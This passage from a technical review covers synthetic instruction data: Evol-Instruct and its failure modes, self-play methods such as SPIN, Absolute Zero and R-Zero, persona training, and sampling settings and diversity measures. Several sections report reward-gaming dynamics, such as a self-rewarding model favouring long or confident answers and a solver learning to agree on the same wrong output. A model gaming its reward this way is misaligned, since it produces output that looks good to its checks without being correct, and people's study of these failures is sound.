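| 70,000 items from Evol-Instruct | 59.0 | 37.2 | 24.0 |
| All 250,000 items from Evol-Instruct | 60.3 | 37.5 | 25.6 |
| Evol-Instruct starting from ShareGPT | 61.9 | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| Evol-Instruct with Llama-2-70B-Chat as teacher | 56.3 | 33.8 | 19.5 |

The comparison with the Alpaca-style data is the most informative because ChatGPT answered both sets. The 15.5-point gap must come from the instructions and any changes they caused in the answers, such as different lengths. Using 3.6 times as many evolved items added only 1.3 points.

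The choice of seeds also affected the results, as using ShareGPT instead of Alpaca raised the average score but lowered the mathematics score. Xu, Sun and colleagues found that only 4.3% of ShareGPT's instructions were mathematical, compared with 11.8% of Alpaca's, and evolution did not make up for the shortage. Vicuna still scored slightly higher than the student trained on 70,000 evolved items on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (52.7 against 50.6).

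In another ablation, the team trained a separate student on the roughly 52,000 items from each round. The average score rose with every round.

### Evolving programming tasks

A later experiment with code did not show the same steady rise. *WizardCoder* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted Evol-Instruct to programming by dropping the in-breadth prompt and changing two of the others. One new operation supplies a piece of wrong code as a misleading reference. The other requires a program whose time or memory use grows more slowly with the size of its input, though the prompt includes an instruction to do this only occasionally.

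Luo and colleagues also planned to stop adding rounds when performance fell. After each round, they fine-tuned a model on all the data so far and tested it on separate problems. Performance peaked after three rounds, when about 20,000 original items had grown to 78,000. Training on this data raised the HumanEval score of StarCoder, a 15-billion-parameter code model, from 33.6 to 57.3.

They then trained on one round at a time, with about 20,000 items each:

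| Data | HumanEval score |
|---|---|
| Original items | 45.7 |
| Round 1 only | 56.1 |
| Round 2 only | 53.0 |
| Round 3 only | 54.3 |
| Round 4 only | 51.2 |

The gap between rounds 1 and 4 is only eight of HumanEval's 164 problems. It could be chance, or it could arise because the teacher solves fewer of the harder tasks. The first round clearly helped, but nothing here suggests that the later rounds are better by themselves. Mixing rounds gave the best results.

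Luo and colleagues checked whether evolution had simply made the training data more like HumanEval. For each HumanEval problem, they found the most similar training item and had GPT-4 rate the similarity. The ratings were low in every round and did not rise.

### Letting a model design the method

WizardCoder needed new prompts because the general ones did not suit programming. Zeng and colleagues automated this work in Auto Evol-Instruct. The starting prompt works for any subject. It tells a model to list ways of making an instruction harder, plan which to use, rewrite the instruction, and review the result for unreasonable parts. A second model, the optimizer, then improves this prompt in a loop:

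1. The first model evolves a batch of ten instructions.
2. The optimizer reads the successive versions and describes what went wrong, for example that the instructions did not become more complex.
3. It revises the prompt to address those problems. The program runs the analysis and revision five times in parallel, which yields five candidate prompts.
4. Each candidate evolves 50 other instructions. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest failure rate and starts again.

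The loop uses only about 2,000 instructions. The best prompt then evolves the whole dataset.

Human-written rules classify a rewrite as failed based on phrases in the answer to the evolved instruction. An answer that begins with "Understood" and ends with a question mark suggests that the evolved instruction contains no task, while "Please provide" suggests that it lacks information. With 50 instructions, each failure changes the failure rate by two percentage points, so a few answers can determine which prompt is kept.

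On GSM8K, a student based on Mistral-7B scored 56.9 after training on about 7,000 original problems. When GPT-4 rewrote the problems, the student scored 63.2 with Evol-Instruct and 70.7 with Auto Evol-Instruct. When GPT-3.5 rewrote them, the scores were 61.4 and 64.4, so the automatic method's advantage was much larger with the stronger model. In chat, Auto Evol-Instruct scored higher than Evol-Instruct on MT-Bench (7.51 against 6.80) but lower on AlpacaEval (84.4% against 86.7%), an older version of the benchmark used for Magpie.

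The GSM8K score fell rapidly after 12 optimization steps. Zeng and colleagues suggest this may be because unnecessary material built up in the prompt.

### How evolved instructions fail

Zeng and colleagues also evolved 200 GSM8K problems with their starting prompt and used a model to look for faults. They give examples of the faults but don't report how often they occurred.

| Failure | Example |
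|---|---|
| Absurd stacked conditions | Nedy may eat crackers only after 5 p.m., standing on one foot, blindfolded and reciting the alphabet backward. |
| Contradiction | Chicken costs both $3 and $2 per kilogram. |
| Wrong mathematics | Emily has seven times as many oranges as Sandra, who has 36, so Emily has 36 to the power of seven. |
| Answer given away | A problem about discounted shoes already states the final price and the amount saved. |
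| Lost question | A problem about a dog-walker's earnings lists the dogs, states the total and asks nothing. |

The phrase-matching rules would probably miss most of these. A model can answer the cracker problem or pick one of the chicken prices without asking for more information. Emily should have 252 oranges, not 78 billion, but a fluent answer could repeat the mistake.

The chicken problem already had two prices before this rewrite. The rewrite kept both and added an equation that converts kilograms to pounds by multiplying by 0.45 instead of dividing.

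Some of the examples that the WizardLM paper uses to illustrate Evol-Instruct are faulty. One chain starts from "1+1=?" and leads to a question about how many times faster light is than sound in a vacuum, where sound cannot travel. Another asks for a proof that 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture", which is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes and is irrelevant to that proof.

Constraints on format cause similar trouble. In *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that evolved instructions still included unreasonable demands, such as a very short answer in four sections. Some constraints also conflict. For example, a reply can't start with a given word if the whole reply must be inside quotation marks, because it would then start with a quotation mark. Qin and colleagues check for such conflicts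 before combining constraints. They also attach a test to each constraint, either a short program or a question for an LLM judge, and drop answers that fail. A judge then screens the instructions for seven common faults. These checks catch more than Evol-Instruct's rules, but checking tone and meaning still depends on the judge.

Constraints can make an answer worse even when a model can satisfy them all. *SEIF* (2026), which evolves instructions during reinforcement learning, includes a task with four facts about a restaurant: its name, its Indian food, its low rating and the place next door. "Midsummer House is a low-rated Indian restaurant near Café Rouge" covers them in ten words. The first version of the instruction requires at least 20 words, and the second at least 25. The third adds a maximum length and also requires descriptive adjectives, the past tense and a clause about the cuisine.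 To comply, a model has to pad the sentence or invent details.

Other successors are designed to control what the rewriting adds. *Tag-Evol* (2025) extracts tags from the seed data and has a model work them into instructions. In its main experiments, the tags come only from the seeds, so new combinations of tags stay within subjects the seeds already cover.

*Scaling Towards the Information Boundary of Instructions through Data Synthesizing* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses Evol-Instruct as one step in a longer pipeline. The pipeline first selects about 1.2 million rare or difficult seeds from a pool of seven million. After evolution, a strong model checks the quality of each new instruction and its similarity to the seed. Later steps generate conversations and write new tasks that target weaknesses found in a trained student model. Llama-3-8B won 36.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2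 after training on the resulting 1.5 million items. It won 8.5% after training on 143,000 items from the original 2023 Evol-Instruct data, and 22.7% after training on 300,000 from Magpie. The sets differ in size, teacher and design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of evolution.

In a more controlled experiment, Du and colleagues trained on subsets of 20,000 items that differed in coverage and depth. Scores rose with both, though coverage seemed to matter more at this size. Their measure of depth combines the number of skills and subjects in an item with an untuned model's loss on it. High loss can indicate a demanding task, but contradictory or garbled text also produces high loss, so selecting for depth without separately checking for such text could favor broken items.

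Failures remain common in newer work on agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In *EvoMCP* (2026), 22% of tasks were invalid in the first round of evolution and 12% were still invalid in the third. Evolution raised the share of tasks that exercised the intended skill from 27.8% to 85.7%. One evolved task about analysts' ratings requires the agent to pool results from three forecast periods before calculating a success rate, whereas in the original task the agent reported each period separately.

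## How does a model produce training data by playing against or talking to itself?

In self-play, a model or several copies of it take different roles, and the output from one role affects what the other does next. In Evol-Instruct, one model also has two roles, rewriting instructions and answering them, but its answers don't affect how it rewrites. The term "self-play" covers four designs.

| Design | Who sets the task | Who answers | What decides that an answer is good |
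|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated conversation | The model, playing a user | The same model or a copy | Usually nothing |
| Playing against an earlier version | An existing dataset | The previous version | A stored answer, or the model's own grade |
| Proposer and solver | The model as proposer | The model as solver | A program's output, or the solver's most common answer |
| Self-critique and self-conversation | People or the model | The model | The model or a teacher, following written principles |

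### Simulated conversation

ChatGPT wrote both sides of every conversation in *Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023). Each prompt gave a topic taken from the question sites Quora and Stack Overflow, and described a human who asks related questions until there are no more and an assistant that "tries not to ask questions". ChatGPT completed the transcript in one go. This produced 111,500 dialogues and cost about $100. The student model trained on them was LLaMA, not ChatGPT.

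Writing a whole dialogue at once made the assistant's turns short, about a fifth shorter on average than Alpaca's answers. For the next version, Xu, Guo and colleagues had a second ChatGPT rewrite the assistant's turns one at a time. On Quora topics, the average turn became about four times as long. Rewriting them this way costs more because every call has to include the conversation so far.

The first version of Baize doesn't check whether an answer is correct or useful. In one published dialogue about a faulty Google Play account, the user asks what to do if clearing the cache doesn't work, and the assistant suggests reinstalling the app, which it had already suggested in its first reply. The simulated user is also unlikely to notice a factual error, because the same model plays both parts. In a later version, the student wrote four answers to each question, ChatGPT ranked them, and the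 student trained on the best one.

CAMEL, a 2023 project, gave two copies of ChatGPT different roles, such as a stock trader who gives instructions and a programmer who carries them out. The programmer sometimes started giving instructions itself, so CAMEL's prompts forbid swapping roles. In other cases the programmer merely repeated the instructions it received, or the two copies got stuck thanking each other and saying goodbye.

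UltraChat, also from 2023, contains about 1.4 million dialogues in which OpenAI's models generated both sides. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) later used its data for a different kind of self-play, which they introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*.

### Playing against an earlier version

Their method, SPIN, starts with a fine-tuned model and a set of instructions *x* with target answers *y*. In each round, the current model *p*ₜ writes its own answer *y*′ to every instruction. Training then produces a new model *p*_θ that favors the target over the old model's answer. It minimizes

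$$L_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{-z})\big], \qquad z = \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}$$

where λ is a positive constant that controls how far the model moves in each round. Before training, the new model equals the old one, so *z* is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the target and halves that of the old answer, then with λ = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The new model learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart by making one likelier and the other less likely. It then writes the answers for the next round.

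The model stops improving once it produces each answer as often as the target data does. The target answer and the model's answer then come from the same distribution, so *z* averages zero whatever the new model is. The loss, log(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), is convex (it curves upward), so its average is at least its value at *z* = 0, about 0.69. The unchanged model already has this loss, so no new model can do better.

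Chen and colleagues also show how the model approaches this point. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probabilities are proportional to

$$p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first appears 80% of the time in the target data but 50% of the time in the model's output. With λ = 2, the model's rate rises to 67%, 74% and then 77% over three rounds.

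Benchmark results levelled off over successive rounds of self-play. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 UltraChat prompts and a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on UltraChat data. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 58.14 before self-play. The first round added 2.66 points and the second 1.32, and the score reached 63.16 after four rounds. Further supervised fine-tuning on the same data added no more than about one point. With self-play, the model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78.

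Chen and colleagues describe the target answers as human, but OpenAI's models wrote UltraChat. SPIN therefore helped the student learn more from a stronger teacher's existing answers. SPIN also treats the target as better because of its source, without comparing the quality of the two answers, even if the student's own answer is more accurate. In a published example, the target was better. Asked how people commute in Southampton, the original model gave precise percentages that it may have invented, while the target answer stated that it had no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model no longer gave percentages.

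In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method from researchers at Meta, the model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them itself, and learns to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest. It is trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss closely resembles SPIN's. The method has no fixed target, so it has no built-in stopping point. But if the model gives higher grades to long or confident answers, the next version will write more of them, and no outside judgement corrects this bias.

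### Setting tasks of the right difficulty

The third design also generates the tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model alternates between proposing tasks and solving them. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to produce the output. As solver, it has to work out one missing part: the output, an input that would produce the output, or a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. The only seed was a program that returns its input unchanged.

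A task passes the Python check only if its program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. The labels are almost always correct because the right answer is defined as the program's output. A label can still be wrong if the program's output varies but happens to match on both runs.

Training is by reinforcement learning. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer, and the proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed:

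$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1-s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

A task that the solver always or never solves would teach it little, so the proposer earns nothing for it. Among the other tasks, the formula gives the highest reward to those the solver solves least often. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved four times earns 0.5. This differs from Zhao and colleagues' own description, which says that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most.

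A seven-billion-parameter coding model improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics tests. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practiced only on code. A three-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2.

Python can't check a mathematics question written in ordinary language. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the solver's own majority vote supplies the label. Two copies of a base model become a proposer, called the Challenger, and a Solver. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If *p̂* is the share of attempts that agree with the label, the Challenger earns

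$$r_{\text{uncertainty}} = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the batch. The reward is highest when five of the ten attempts agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those with three to seven matching answers. The Solver trains on these and earns a reward whenever it reproduces the label.

Here *p̂* measures how often the Solver's answers agree, not whether they are correct. If five answers match, the Solver may be getting the question right half the time or making the same mistake half the time. The question may also be ambiguous, with the Solver reading it one way half the time. The Challenger earns the full reward in all three cases.

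Huang and colleagues compared the labels with answers from stronger models. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, including its average score on seven mathematics tests.

| Round | Mathematics score | Correct labels according to GPT-4o | Correct labels according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
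| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42.2% |

Accuracy clearly declines when measured against either reference model, but the measured levels differ. The 14-point gap in round 3 is larger than sampling error would normally produce with 200 questions in one check and 500 in the other, so the choice of reference model or the selection of questions must also have affected the result. Neither check used human answers, so the true accuracy is uncertain.

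Wrong labels don't fully explain the later drop in scores. The Solver was still improving in round 3, when between a third and half of its labels were wrong. A 0.6-billion-parameter model's scores began to fall after round 1, when only about 29% of its labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce diversity or amplify the model's biases, a process related to model collapse.

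Using separate models for the two roles worked better than using one model for both. When one model played both roles, only 63.4% of labels were correct in round 1 and 32.6% in round 3, and the mathematics score peaked after round 1. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote.

Absolute Zero's outside check did not guarantee a better score. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 46.4 in mathematics with Absolute Zero and between 49 and 50 with R-Zero. The test favored R-Zero, which had practiced on mathematics questions, while Absolute Zero had practiced on code. On general reasoning, a model based on Llama scored 16.0 with Absolute Zero and 11.1 with R-Zero.

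### What the 2026 successors changed

A later paper, *Tempo-Zero* (2026), measured how often a majority vote fails. It trains models on questions about video and computes the correct answers by running programs, so it could compare those answers with the labels that a vote among eight attempts would have given. The vote failed to give the correct label for 56.8% of question groups with a four-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with an eight-billion-parameter model. Requiring unanimity would not solve the problem, because in 21.3% of the smaller model's groups all eight attempts gave the same wrong answer.

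The decline over rounds also appears in VisPlay, which applies self-play to images. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VisPlay's label accuracy fell from an estimated 72% to 61% over three rounds. The paper's own method has a model describe an image in a structured form. A visual checker tests each claim in the description, and a program then writes questions and calculates their answers. The calculation is reliable, but a label can still be wrong if the checker accepts a false claim about the image.

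Some successors apply exact checks to new subjects. *CompassPlay* (2026) uses Python to check code and Lean 4, a proof checker, to check mathematics. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the model proposes optimization problems, and optimization software helps establish their best values. Proof checkers and optimization software work only on formal statements, so if the proposer also describes a problem in words, a separate check has to confirm that the description matches the formal version.

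Another approach, *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026), rewards R-Zero's Challenger for questions on which three solvers disagree. Two are the same Qwen-based model at different temperatures, and the third is a smaller Llama model. On three sets of competition mathematics, the student scored 1.34 points higher on average than a student from R-Zero's first round, but it scored 0.6 points lower on GSM8K. The new method included an additional round of Challenger training, which may account for some of the gain. A question still earns more than half of the disagreement reward if the two Qwen solvers agree and the Llama model is wrong. The labels still come from a majority vote. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge as a third role.

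Self-play can also stall because the proposer stops learning. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a solver whose answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next. Its attempts at nearly every problem then either all succeeded or all failed, so the proposer earned almost no reward. Training the solver with a different method kept its answers varied and prevented the stall.

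A model can keep improving after the first few rounds. In *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains vision-language models without outside data, an eight-billion-parameter model's score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds. Average accuracy kept rising for two more rounds. Five rounds is a short run, so accuracy could still decline later.

### Critique and conversation for conduct

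The fourth design addresses how a model should behave, which often has no single correct answer. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, has a model answer a harmful request, criticize its answer according to a written principle, and revise it. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the revised answers as labels. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its choices are used to train a reward model.

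People write the principles but don't correct individual answers. A principle can draw the model's attention to a fault it would otherwise ignore, such as an insult in a helpful reply. But the model still interprets the principle in each case. If it doesn't recognize medical advice as dangerous, the advice will probably remain after the critique.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used written principles to give models a personality. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including humorous, loving and deliberately malicious ones. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following these statements, and the student answered the same prompts without them. They then used DPO to train the student to prefer the teacher's answers.

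Next, the student generated data about its new character. It wrote 10,000 responses to ten self-reflection prompts, such as one to write its own biography. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself that had the same persona. The student was then trained on all 12,000 texts with supervised fine-tuning. The conversations were much more varied than the reflections but not always more useful. For example, two sarcastic copies discussed in great detail how to watch paint dry.

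No step checks these texts for accuracy. In one biography, a relaxed version of Llama explains its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI", a joke that suits the persona but is factually false.

To test whether the character lasted, Maiya and colleagues had the trained model continue from a first reply written by the original model. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the continuation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 0.79 after training on the teacher's data alone and 0.95 after further training on the self-generated data. The other two models showed similar gains. Some of the improvement may come from the additional training itself, since Maiya and colleagues did not test an equal amount of data from another source.

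The student's answers also became more coherent according to GLM 4.5 Air, but that model was the teacher as well as the judge. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model-based evaluation may be circular and recommend checking it against human judgments. They conclude that only the malicious persona notably reduced capabilities, but Qwen 2.5 7B's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the loving persona, well outside the reported margin of error.

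### What an outside check needs to cover

Only the designs that use code execution, a proof checker or optimization software have a reliable outside check on every new item. SPIN uses outside answers but doesn't verify them. Self-Rewarding Language Models, R-Zero and Constitutional AI's critique step reuse the model's own judgement, although Constitutional AI gives it human-written principles to apply. This can still help, as the vote in CoT-Self-Instruct did, and a model may detect a fault on rereading, but the mistakes it makes consistently will remain.

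Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested which part of an outside check matters most. In Absolute Zero, Python filters out unusable tasks and marks the solver's answers. Pu, Weng and colleagues switched these two functions on and off separately while training Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs, then repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every accepted program has exactly one output. The ranges combine runs with different rewards for the proposer.

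| Filter on tasks | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement among its attempts | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct output | Below 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement among its attempts | Below 1% | 18–38% |

The solver improved with the filter on, even when its reward depended only on agreement. Training on Python without the filter failed, even when the solver was rewarded for the correct output. The proposer had begun writing programs whose output depended on chance or on how Python displays decimals, so the solver often had no stable answer to learn. The artificial language rules out such programs, and in that language the solver stayed near its original accuracy when rewarded for correct outputs.

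Rewarding agreement created a different problem, because all 16 attempts earn the full reward even if they give the same wrong output. Without the filter, the solver learned to give the same output across attempts, whether or not it was correct. This happened faster when the proposer's reward used Python's correct outputs, apparently because the proposer then wrote cleaner tasks, which made agreement easier.

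A developer who watches only test accuracy could miss early signs of damage from a filter that lets through some failed tasks. When Pu, Weng and colleagues admitted 5% of the tasks that had failed the check, accuracy on separate test questions barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%, but the gap between agreement and actual accuracy on the training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. When they admitted 40%, test accuracy fell to 0.4%.

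These experiments used one small model and tasks with exact answers, so the thresholds may not apply elsewhere. The results still suggest that developers should check whether a generated question has a definite answer before worrying about how to reward the solver. R-Zero checks this only weakly, by discarding questions on which the Solver's answers agree too little.

Even with the strict filter, training could not continue indefinitely. Late in the run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the training pool, mainly because few were still at a suitable difficulty. Pu and colleagues recommend occasionally adding tasks from outside. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) similarly shows R-Zero's Challenger a few human examples and mixes human tasks into the Solver's training. It also describes SPICE, which draws both its tasks and their answers from a large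 collection of documents.

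## What do sampling settings and prompts do to diversity?

When no new tasks come from outside, all the variety in a corpus has to come from the teacher, which may produce only a handful of different texts when given the same prompt a thousand times. Two simple ways for developers to get more variety are to change how the program randomly picks each token and to change the prompt.

### Temperature, top-p and min-p

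A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, called a logit. The program divides the logits by the temperature *T* and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

This is the same as raising each original probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely one (greedy decoding). Higher temperatures flatten the distribution.

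Suppose the most likely next token is valid and has a probability of 0.90. Nine other valid tokens have a probability of 0.01 each, and a thousand invalid tokens, any of which would spoil the text, share the remaining 0.01.

| Setting | Likeliest token | Nine other valid tokens | Thousand invalid tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| *T* = 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| *T* = 1.5 | 51% | 23% | 26% |
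| *T* = 2 | 19% | 18% | 63% |
| *T* = 1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| *T* = 2, then min-p 0.1 | 51% | 49% | 0 |

A temperature of 2 replaces each token's probability with its square root before rescaling, which increases the rarest tokens' probabilities by the largest factor. Suppose there are a thousand invalid tokens, each with a probability of 0.00001. Before rescaling, the temperature multiplies each of those probabilities by 316, but it multiplies a probability of 0.01 by only 10.

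The risk also builds up over a text. If each of 100 such positions had a 1% chance of an invalid token, only 37% of texts would contain none. At a temperature of 1.5, ten such positions would reduce that share to 5%.

Top-p and min-p remove unlikely tokens before one is drawn. Top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*. With a top-p of 0.9, the setting the Evol-Instruct team used, the first token reaches the limit on its own, so the program never picks any of the nine alternatives.

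Min-p keeps every token with at least a given fraction of the top token's probability. At a temperature of 1, a min-p of 0.1 removes every token with a probability below 0.09, which again leaves one token. At a temperature of 2, the top token's probability is only 0.189, so the limit falls to 0.0189. The nine alternatives, at 0.0200 each, are just above the limit, and the invalid tokens are far below it. This is the ideal result, but a min-p of 0.11 would have removed all nine alternatives.

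### Measuring diversity

The simplest measure of diversity is the number of distinct n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams. Like the ROUGE-L filter in Self-Instruct, it only measures wording, so paraphrases and gibberish can score well. Larger sets tend to score lower because common phrases recur, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size.

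Jaccard distance compares the sets of words in two texts, *A* and *B*:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have a distance of 0 because they contain the same words. "How do I boil an egg?" and "What's the best way to cook eggs in water?" share no words, so their distance is 1.

An embedding model turns each text into a vector and gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, so the two egg questions would count as similar. The usual distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. However, averaging this distance over all pairs can hide repetition. A set with 50 copies each of two texts that are at a distance of 1 has an average of 0.505. A set of 100 different texts, each at a distance of 0.5 from all the others, has an average of 0.500, so the set with only two different texts appears slightly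 more diverse.

The Vendi score distinguishes these sets. It starts from the matrix *K* of similarities between all *n* texts, takes the eigenvalues λᵢ of *K*/*n*, and computes

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is an effective number of different texts, which is 2 for the first set and about 19 for the second. This number depends on the embedding model. Varied prompts can also raise it even if the teacher gives only one answer to each, so *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) uses a conditional version, which divides the score for prompt-answer pairs by the score for the prompts alone.

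None of these measures reflects whether a text is correct or makes sense, so a score that rises with temperature may simply mean the model is generating more nonsense.

### Why no cutoff works everywhere

In the worked example, every valid token is more likely than every invalid one, so a well-placed cutoff separates them perfectly. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this property "order calibration" in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They tested 14 models and found that real distributions often lack it.

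In one demonstration, Qwen3.5-35B wrote very short stories beginning with "In". Each story had a different token forced into the next position, the model finished it greedily, and a judge model graded it from 1 to 10. The story with the most likely token, "2045", scored 10. So did those with the 201st ("Obsidian"), the 507th (which completes the word "Inebriated") and even the 35,007th ("Darth", for a story set in Darth Vader's castle). But the 508th token was a Chinese word in an English sentence, and the 208th produced the misspelling "Ineeded", which a cutoff low enough to allow "Inebriated" would also allow.

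In a broader test, Banayeeanzade and colleagues used open-ended requests such as jokes and poems, and tried 100 candidate tokens at each of three consecutive positions. For every possible cutoff, they calculated precision (the share of kept tokens that are valid) and recall (the share of valid continuations that remain reachable). Even among the best cutoffs, higher precision meant lower recall, and the trade-off was worse at each later position. Larger models did slightly better overall, but when precision had to be 0.8, recall stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size.

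Some of this mixing may come from the judge, which agreed with human labels only 81% of the time. Its errors would make valid and invalid tokens look mixed even if the model ranked them perfectly. Tasks with a known set of valid answers avoid this problem. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, keeping exactly as many top tokens as there were valid ones gave full diversity with no invalid answers, so the model had ranked every valid token above the invalid ones. But the ranking failed when models had to write random numbers with a condition on their sum. So the mixing is real at least under constraints of this kind, and methods such as Evol-Instruct deliberately add constraints.

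In the state-naming task, the model also put most of the probability on a few states, and no fixed top-p or min-p setting separated valid tokens from invalid ones. A fixed top-p works only if valid tokens always hold about the same total probability, and a fixed min-p works only if their probabilities always stay within the same ratio of the top token's. Raising the temperature made the rarer states more likely, but invalid answers dominated before the states came close to being equally likely. Stronger models also favor a few answers. When asked for a random city, GPT-5.5 nearly always answered "Valparaíso, Chile".

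Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe this as a failure of shape calibration, which requires each token's probability to be proportional to the number of valid texts that continue from it. That standard is right for random states or digits but less obviously so for instruction data, because a developer may want common questions to appear more often than obscure ones.

To estimate how much variety the cutoffs lose, one experiment restricted the first two tokens to ones the judge had labeled valid and then let the model continue normally. The average embedding distance between outputs was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p. The comparison included only settings that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. The restricted run also drew its first token uniformly from 1,000 valid ones, so some of its advantage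 comes from a flatter distribution and not from better sorting of valid tokens from invalid ones.

### How small losses compound

A loss at one position would matter little if it did not recur throughout the text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for texts with *m* hard positions, where any cutoff must either admit some invalid tokens or discard some valid continuations. Let η and ρ be minus the logarithms of the precision and recall at stake at each hard position: unless the cutoff gives up more than η, it loses at least ρ. If a share 1 − δ of the finished texts has to be valid, the share of valid texts that the model can still reach is at most

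$$\exp\left(-\rho\left(m - \frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)\right)$$

whenever the inner bracket is positive. Suppose there are 50 hard positions, each of which loses 10% of the valid continuations unless the program accepts more than 2% invalid tokens. If 80% of the texts have to be valid, the program can afford the looser cutoff at only 11 positions. The other 39 each lose a tenth, so less than 2% of the valid texts remain reachable.

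The proof assumes that the program picks uniformly from the tokens it keeps. Real sampling follows the model's probabilities, so a rare invalid token does less harm than the formula implies, and a looser cutoff may be acceptable at more positions.

A companion theorem deals with temperature alone. It assumes that valid tokens always rank first, that probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next, and that the number of valid choices at a position does not depend on the earlier text. If a text has two valid choices at each of 20 positions and 95% of outputs must be valid, the effective number of different texts is at most 1.3% of the roughly one million possible. Likewise, in experiments with random digits, the trade-off between validity and diversity became steeper as sequences grew from two digits to four.

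### The right amount of randomness in the wrong places

A developer could instead raise the temperature until the output is as varied as human text. Wu and Farnia tried this with OLMo, a model whose training data is public. They took short openings from that data and compared the model's continuations with the real ones. The conditional Vendi score, which measures variety, was 339 for the real continuations, 297 for ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, 287 with a top-p of 0.9 and 219 for greedy decoding. With a different embedding model, the gap between real text and ordinary sampling shrank from 41 to 10. Two other model families, Pythia and GPT-Neo, also produced less variety than their training data.

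The loss is also visible in word counts. The United Kingdom and the United States together made up about 40% of all country mentions in greedy continuations, compared with less than 13% in the real text.

A temperature of about 1.9 raised OLMo's conditional entropy, the logarithm of this score, to the level of the training data. But only 93% of the generated text fell within the estimated range of the real continuations, and it was harder for a separate language model to predict than real text (an average loss of 4.94 against 4.68). Some of the added randomness had produced continuations that people would not have written.

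Wu and Farnia propose generating ten continuations for each opening and giving more weight to the underrepresented ones. When a model completed a sentence about a vibrant North American city, for example, this lowered Vancouver's share from 19.8% to 13.7% and raised Miami's from 1.8% to 4.6%. The reweighted text stayed closer to the range of the real data, at 98%. Wu and Farnia count its low loss of 3.71 as an improvement, but text that is much more predictable than the training data doesn't match it either. Reweighting also cannot add a city the model never wrote.

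### Why post-training narrows a teacher

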